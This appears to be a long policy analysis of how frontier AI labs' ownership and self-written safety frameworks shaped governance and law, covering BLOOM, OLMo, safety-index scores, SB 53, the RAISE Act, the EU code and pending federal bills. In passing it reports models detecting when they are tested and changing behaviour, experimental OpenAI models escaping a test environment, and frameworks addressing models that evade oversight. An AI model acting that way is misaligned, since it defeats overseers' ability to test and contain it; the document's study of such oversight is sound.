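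BigScience went further, using public money. More than a thousand researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, built a model called BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer near Paris. With 176 billion parameters, BLOOM was slightly larger than GPT-3, but it came out two years later and generally performed worse. The grant of computing time was worth about €3 million. Eight months after BLOOM, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost about a dozen times that amount to train. BigScience had been planned as a one-year workshop, so it had no organisation that could have asked for a larger grant and no board that anyone could have taken over.

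The Allen Institute for AI has lasted longer because the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen funded it on the scale of an endowment. It publishes its OLMo models with their training data and code. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised it $152 million. That was a large award for open research, but it would have paid for about a day and a half of Anthropic's compute a year later.

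In September 2025, Swiss universities released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters and training data in more than a thousand languages. They wanted a model that public bodies could inspect and that respected website owners' requests not to use their text. Observers compared its abilities with those of Meta's models from the year before. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio started in Montreal in June 2025 with about $30 million in gifts, does not aim to compete. Bengio hopes to build a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a check on companies' AI agents.

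### The structural predictions against a wider sample

The structural explanation predicts that labs without a rich backer will leave the frontier, and this has held up well. None of the five labs that began outside business makes leading models. Mistral has raised far less than the American companies and has fallen behind them. Even xAI, founded by one of the richest people in the world, needed SpaceX's financial backing in less than three years. In November 2026, Musk reportedly told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*), only three months after SiliconANGLE reported the release of a new flagship model (2026, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*).

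The list is weaker support than it appears, because Apertus and LawZero did not try to reach the frontier and so could not be forced out. EleutherAI did try, and BigScience matched the size of an older model. DeepSeek, which has a much smaller backer, is also a partial exception.

Nearly every lab near the frontier has the predicted tie to a large cloud or chip company, but so do several labs far from it. Nvidia helps pay for the Allen Institute's computers, and Google and CoreWeave lent computers to EleutherAI. BigScience and Apertus got their compute from governments. Among strong labs, DeepSeek comes closest to being an exception, because its owner bought the hardware.

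xAI shows that the dependence can run the other way. Anthropic now pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, according to Axios. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to 80% of SpaceX's entire revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect a customer that large to have influence over its supplier. Ehsan points to the risk for SpaceX, a short exit clause that could undo the arrangement. Musk now has a strong financial interest in the success of a rival lab.

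The prediction that control follows money holds up poorly in a wider sample of labs. It holds where one owner pays for everything, as at Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, but at Meta, SpaceX and Thinking Machines, founders outvote the investors. Founder control counts against the prediction only if founders act against investors' wishes, as Zuckerberg did at Meta, though outside AI. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter publicly asked him to limit spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. He cut jobs the next month, but Meta's virtual reality division lost about $16 billion in 2023. A chief executive without voting control would have found it much harder to keep spending so much.

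Special founder shares are a form of lock-in that protects founders, not a public purpose. Facebook's founders created theirs in 2009, long before the cost of training language models was a concern, and the shares have survived every change in the company's business since. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, Musk can elect a majority of directors for as long as he holds most of the Class B votes. Zuckerberg and Musk are the kind of controlling shareholders that Bebchuk and Roe expected to keep control.

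How a lab began still makes a difference, though the evidence on this prediction is mixed. xAI supports the structural view, since its benefit status disappeared without opposition, while OpenAI and Anthropic count against it. All three cases would fit a rule that a founding term lasts if it gives power to someone other than the controlling shareholder, such as a foundation that appoints directors, but not if it is only a purpose that the controlling shareholder can delete. That rule rests on one failure and two survivals, and Thinking Machines is too young to count as either. Founding form also affected which labs competed at all. OpenAI is the only lab in the table that began as a charity and now builds leading models, and it got there by creating a company that could take investors' money.

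### Does conduct follow ownership?

Almost all labs near the frontier now depend on a rich backer, but legal control still varies widely. Labs' behavior could be related to either factor, or to neither. The most useful recent comparison of their behavior is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety testing, published policies and harm from products. The whistleblowing column shows the institute's own rating of how well each company's policy protects staff who report problems.

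| Lab | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Whistleblowing policy (maximum 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 5.6 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with unusual governance, took the top two places among the nine companies ranked. A random ranking would put any particular pair there only once in 36 times. The result appears to support the founders' choices, but it is partly circular because the experts' evidence on governance included each company's legal structure. Without the governance grades, the remaining letter grades average roughly 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, a wholly owned subsidiary. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind almost disappears, and Google DeepMind slightly outscores it on whistleblowing.

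Companies with no special structure take every place from third down. Google and Musk have almost total control of DeepMind and xAI respectively, yet the two labs' scores differ by a factor of three. Legal control by itself therefore explains little about a lab's conduct. The aims of the person in control and what the lab can afford matter more.

Wealth is a plausible alternative explanation. Among the five labs in Epoch AI's compute estimates, the safety scores follow the ranking by compute, except that Anthropic, third in compute, comes first. However, chance alone would produce a match at least this close about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been working the longest, but he declined to speculate.

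The index's reviewers found that Meta, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had weakened or abandoned its pledge to pause, and that all four had reversed earlier bans on military uses.

Labs also differ less than their charters suggest in who can stop a model. The reviewers thought it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they found no defined decision-making authority for safety at xAI. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that sits below the Foundation's safety committee, and Meta's framework gives its board no say over releases. DeepSeek, Mistral and the Allen Institute publish their models' weights, so nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, regardless of the lab's governing documents.

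The most visible interventions in the summer of 2026 came from government. The US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its new Fable 5 model within days of its June release, according to the Future of Life Institute. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's Foundation initiated either restriction.

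The grades need some caution. The institute relied mostly on public information and acknowledges that it often cannot separate bad practice from poor disclosure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and the three lowest-graded labs are all among them. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped from a test environment. The institute also wants binding rules on all labs, and one of its co-founders, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Outside reviewers set the grades, but people with other priorities might have chosen different indicators.

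### Few cases and visible survivors

Fourteen labs is a very small sample. Suppose that every lab started outside business had the same independent chance of reaching and staying at the frontier. Even if that chance were as high as about 45%, all five such labs would fail about one time in twenty. If only EleutherAI and BigScience really tried, the chance could be as high as about 78% and both would still fail one time in twenty. The counts alone therefore prove almost nothing. The case that charities can't keep up rests mainly on how much frontier work costs, and the small sample is consistent with it.

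These labs are not independent cases. Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines all have founders from OpenAI, as does xAI through Musk, and Mistral's founders came from DeepMind and Meta. If several founders keep extra votes, they may have responded separately to the same pressure, as the structural explanation predicts. They may instead have drawn the same lesson from Altman's dismissal, which would be closer to path dependence because an event at OpenAI would have influenced how other companies are governed.

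The track record is also short. Seven of the fourteen labs began in 2023 or later, and xAI kept its benefit status for little more than a year. The structures of Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines have not yet faced the kind of pressure that broke up OpenAI's 2023 board. These labs would become much better evidence if either had to raise tens of billions of dollars, because its founders would then have to defend terms agreed when the sums were small.

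Inflection AI, which Mustafa Suleyman and Reid Hoffman helped to found in 2022, was a public benefit corporation (PBC) like Anthropic and raised $1.3 billion in 2023, partly from Microsoft and Nvidia. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. Microsoft did not have to buy Inflection or change its charter. A comparison of only today's leading labs, two of which are PBCs, would leave out Inflection and make the PBC look like a form that survives at the frontier.

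## Did the companies' head start shape the law?

In July 2023, Inflection AI also joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary promises at the White House. The seven companies promised to test models before release, let outsiders look for flaws, guard their model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and report publicly on what their systems could do. No American statute required any of this. By late 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, and all three require a developer to write a safety framework and follow it. The labs had been writing such frameworks for two years before California required one. If the labs settled the form of the law before legislators acted, their early choices affected far more than their own companies.

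### From company policy to statute

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, came up with the idea of policies that set stricter protections for more dangerous models in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic was the first to try it, that September, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. METR's list of developers with such policies grew to twelve, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

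Governments soon asked for more of the same. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks and to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. Twenty companies have signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute.

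The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure. Legislators wrote these duties in broad terms and left the details to a code of practice. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write its own framework and follow it.

| Step | What companies had to do | Why officials built on existing practice |
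| --- | --- | --- |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Keep voluntary promises, with no penalty for breaking them | Officials had no statute to enforce and much less technical expertise than the labs |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish safety frameworks, again voluntarily | Several companies already had frameworks, so signing cost them little |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Write and follow a framework, if they signed | The AI Act's duties were about to apply, and starting from nothing would have taken longer |
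| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Write, publish and follow a framework, or pay a penalty | A stricter bill had failed after companies lobbied against it |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Much the same | Legislators could borrow California's definitions |

The stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, is the best evidence of what other rules were possible. It would have placed duties on developers, auditors and operators of computing clusters, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. None of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York includes the shutdown duty. But SB 1047 also relied on safety protocols that developers would write themselves. Both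 the strict bill and the mild one therefore included the companies' template, and the veto affected how much else the law would contain.

One governor made that decision within about a month, so the veto looks like a critical juncture. If the chance that California's law in late 2026 would have no shutdown duty rose from 50% before the veto to 90% after it, Capoccia and Kelemen's formula gives a score of about 1.2.

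New York's experience suggests that the starting chance was higher. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation of models and protected whistleblowers, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed did neither. California's legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, companies would probably have pressed for amendments and might well have got them. With a starting probability of 0.7, the veto's score falls to about 0.6.

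### Why legislators kept the companies' form

The labs' expertise is the most obvious reason. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Ball (2025) lists seven safety tasks that only the developer could take primary responsibility for, such as monitoring for illicit use and making models resistant to manipulation. Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify labs that opt in, and that certified labs be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

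But doing the safety work is different from setting the standard for it. Makers of medical devices also know their products better than any official, yet the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides what evidence they must produce and can withdraw a product. Rost rates accountability under this system as strong, and the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025. Most of these are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess, whereas recent frontier models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. The labs' expertise means they must take part in the safety work, but it is a weaker reason for them to write the rules.

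A second mechanism is the difficulty of starting over, and its clearest example began with a government. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York used the same threshold in their laws. This fits the pattern Stinchcombe described, in which an arrangement persists after its original cause is gone.

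The 10^26 threshold has become less useful over time. Ball points out that thresholds of this kind missed the first "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main run. CSIS found only three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026, though that is probably an undercount. Legislators still kept the threshold because companies and lawyers already knew it.

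Companies have also lobbied for rules that resemble what they already do. In 2023 OpenAI called for the government to license powerful models. In June 2026 its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* proposed a national framework that would build on the "emerging consensus" in the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes this as "reverse federalism", since Washington would copy the states. The states had largely written the labs' existing practices into law, so a federal law modelled on theirs would make those practices national.

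CSIS offers a rival explanation for why the rules are so alike, arguing that company policies, state bills and European rules evolved together because the same people worked on all of them. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The idea of a safety policy came from METR, a nonprofit, which also fits this account. So does the fact that, of the frameworks CSIS compared, only the one Anthropic had proposed to legislators lacks measures to protect models from theft.

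Mandatory outside evaluation is a better test of the two accounts, because Bengio and other prominent researchers wanted it and most companies did not. California and New York dropped it from their laws, and the EU code allows exceptions, for instance when a developer can't find suitable experts. Only Illinois made it a firm requirement. Where the participants disagreed, the companies usually got their way, which suggests that they had more influence than "coevolution" implies.

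### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 lists the topics that a large developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide how demanding the framework is. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the developer may revise the framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the statute provides "disclosure of intent", but that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance.

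The incentive to promise less under such a law shows in the differences between OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet "baseline legal requirements".

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models at the critical level of danger | OpenAI stops developing them further | OpenAI does not deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
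| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases, when a model might evade oversight |
| Manipulation of the public | No longer a critical risk | Listed, without levels of danger |
| California's penalty for not following it | Does not apply directly | Applies |

Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down", which is fair on most rows of the table but slightly too harsh on development. OpenAI says in the new framework that it may approve continued development of a model whose remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it might otherwise refuse, though that is much weaker than a promise to stop.

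OpenAI's defence is that the two documents serve different purposes. When it announced the new framework, it said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later, it provided some evidence for this by pausing part of its training because its Astra model was approaching the critical level in cyberattack skills. OpenAI paused under the voluntary Preparedness Framework, and California's penalties would not have required it to.

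The law also made OpenAI add a subject to its safety framework. In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The EU code covers large-scale manipulation, so the subject returned in the 2026 framework. The entry is thin. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no thresholds, and thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. A regulator can make a company address a subject, but the company still decides how much to say unless the rules set a minimum.

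Another weakness of the voluntary document is that OpenAI maintained it less carefully than the legal framework, even though it was more ambitious. OpenAI had said it would review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year and add safeguards before any model reached the critical level. Not For Private Gain says it then classed Astra as critical without having done so. Under the legal framework, by contrast, OpenAI must carry out a yearly assessment and publish material changes within 30 days.

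A $1 million fine is unlikely to explain the cautious drafting, because OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $1 million every ten minutes. Companies are probably more worried about publicity and about creating evidence for other lawsuits. Not For Private Gain reports claims that OpenAI broke California's law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Nobody has shown that these claims led to the narrower framework in May, but any company's lawyers would have learned from them that an ambitious safety document can be a liability.

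### Acting early and knowing little

Before any of these laws existed, scholars had argued that early arrangements shape later ones. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, drew on Pierson's work to argue that the first institutions for governing AI would "constrain or catalyse" what came afterwards. Institutions are hard to change once they exist, and in a crisis officials tend to use the bodies and texts they already have because that is faster than creating new ones. Stix added that deciding not to create an institution can also have lasting effects.

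Stix wrote about bodies that governments set up, such as a possible European AI agency, and did not test the claim on company policies. The argument applies to them reasonably well, because the labs' frameworks were available when legislators needed a text. But a company policy should be easier to replace than a public agency, because it has none of the staff, budget or legal powers that make an agency hard to abolish.

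In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge explained why governments so often act too late. While a technology is new, they can steer it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, customers and laws have adapted to it, and changing course is slow and expensive. Asking companies to write their own frameworks is a sensible response to the early lack of knowledge. Legislators in 2023 could not have written good technical standards, and the 10^26 threshold shows how quickly a precise rule can go out of date.

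Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. By that standard, the companies' influence does the most damage when it removes other people's power to make corrections. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft federal law that Anthropic circulated to members of Congress in October 2026. It would have required outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for them or defined a safe model. To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have weighed the harm an order would do to the developer. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, leaving only Congress able to strengthen the rules.

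Hashim, a critic of the draft, credits it with good provisions on security and on AI systems that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The episode still shows how a company might use its reputation for safety to lock in rules at a level it finds comfortable.

### Bills with the power to block a model

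Congress did not follow Anthropic's draft. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (4 December 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted three serious bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | What else it would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
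| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest beyond the companies' template but keeps part of it. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks among the Act's provisions, but Jacobs said the aim was that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise". Thelen would call this layering, because companies would still write the frameworks, but officials with their own standards and access would oversee them.

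The bills' position on state law has changed quickly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated the Great American AI Act, a draft that would have overridden state laws on model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but harmful on balance because of the override. The first version of the FRONTIER Act followed in July and also aimed at uniform national standards (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September a Senate draft combined federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three December bills would override stronger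 state laws.

The path is not locked in if legislators can reconsider it this much within six months. But none of the three bills is law, and Congress has a poor record of passing such bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost at once. If the compute behind leading models kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training runs would become about eleven times bigger in that time.

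State attorneys general can act sooner, and some of their powers come from laws the companies could not have shaped in advance. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, under which the company's own text defines most of what counts as a violation. But the state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older, general laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI over risks to minors. The companies could only ask Congress to limit these laws. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft was written to prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

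### Would rivalry with China have kept the rules light?

On the structural reading, this history matters little. The United States wants to build advanced AI before China does, so its rules would have been light whoever wrote the first safety policy. The Trump administration has repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason for light regulation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an end to "red tape and onerous regulation", and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress also considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation but dropped the idea.

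Rivalry with China helps explain why federal law lagged behind the states, but it explains the events of 2026 less well, because the government became stricter even though the competition had not eased. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House then considered requiring review of such models before release, but its June order made review voluntary. On 12 June it used export controls, which are designed to keep technology from rivals, to block foreign citizens' access to Mythos and Fable. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies had helped keep that requirement out of state law in California and New York, and it returned under an administration that opposed regulation.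 Competition with China can therefore be a reason for tighter control once officials see a model as a weapon.

Rivalry also does little to explain why companies write their own frameworks. The European Union is not a leading contender in the AI race, yet its code also relies on company-written frameworks. Its member governments were reluctant to burden frontier developers, but largely to protect Europe's own industry. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass security assessments before offering many generative AI services to the public, although its officials are concerned mainly with political content. A government can therefore compete in AI and still insist on approving products first. American officials did not start from that model in 2023, largely because of the documents the labs had already written.
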